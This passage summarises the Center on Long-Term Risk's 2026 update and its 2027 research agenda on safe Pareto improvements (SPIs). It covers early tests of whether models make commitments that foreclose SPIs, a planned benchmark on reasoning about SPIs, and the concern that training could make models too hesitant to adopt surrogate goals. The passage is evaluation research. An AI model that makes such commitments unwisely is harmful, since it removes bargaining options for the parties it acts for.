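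According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the Center had published a brief report on its first tests of whether models would make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs. It was also building a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) to measure how well models understand and reason about SPIs. Proposed tasks include finding and repairing errors in theoretical claims, and noticing when a document confuses different meanings of what an agent would have done without an SPI. The update adds that a staff shortage was holding the work back.

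*CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans* (DiGiovanni, November 2026) explains why present-day models matter even though later systems will probably be better placed to carry out SPIs. Early decisions could remove the option of using SPIs or leave other parties with no incentive to take part, and both risks are greater if AI systems are not especially good at reasoning about SPIs.

The Center warns that training models to avoid such mistakes might make them too slow to adopt commitments that support SPIs. A model that learned to put off every commitment might put off adopting a surrogate goal, which may work only if the agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitment.
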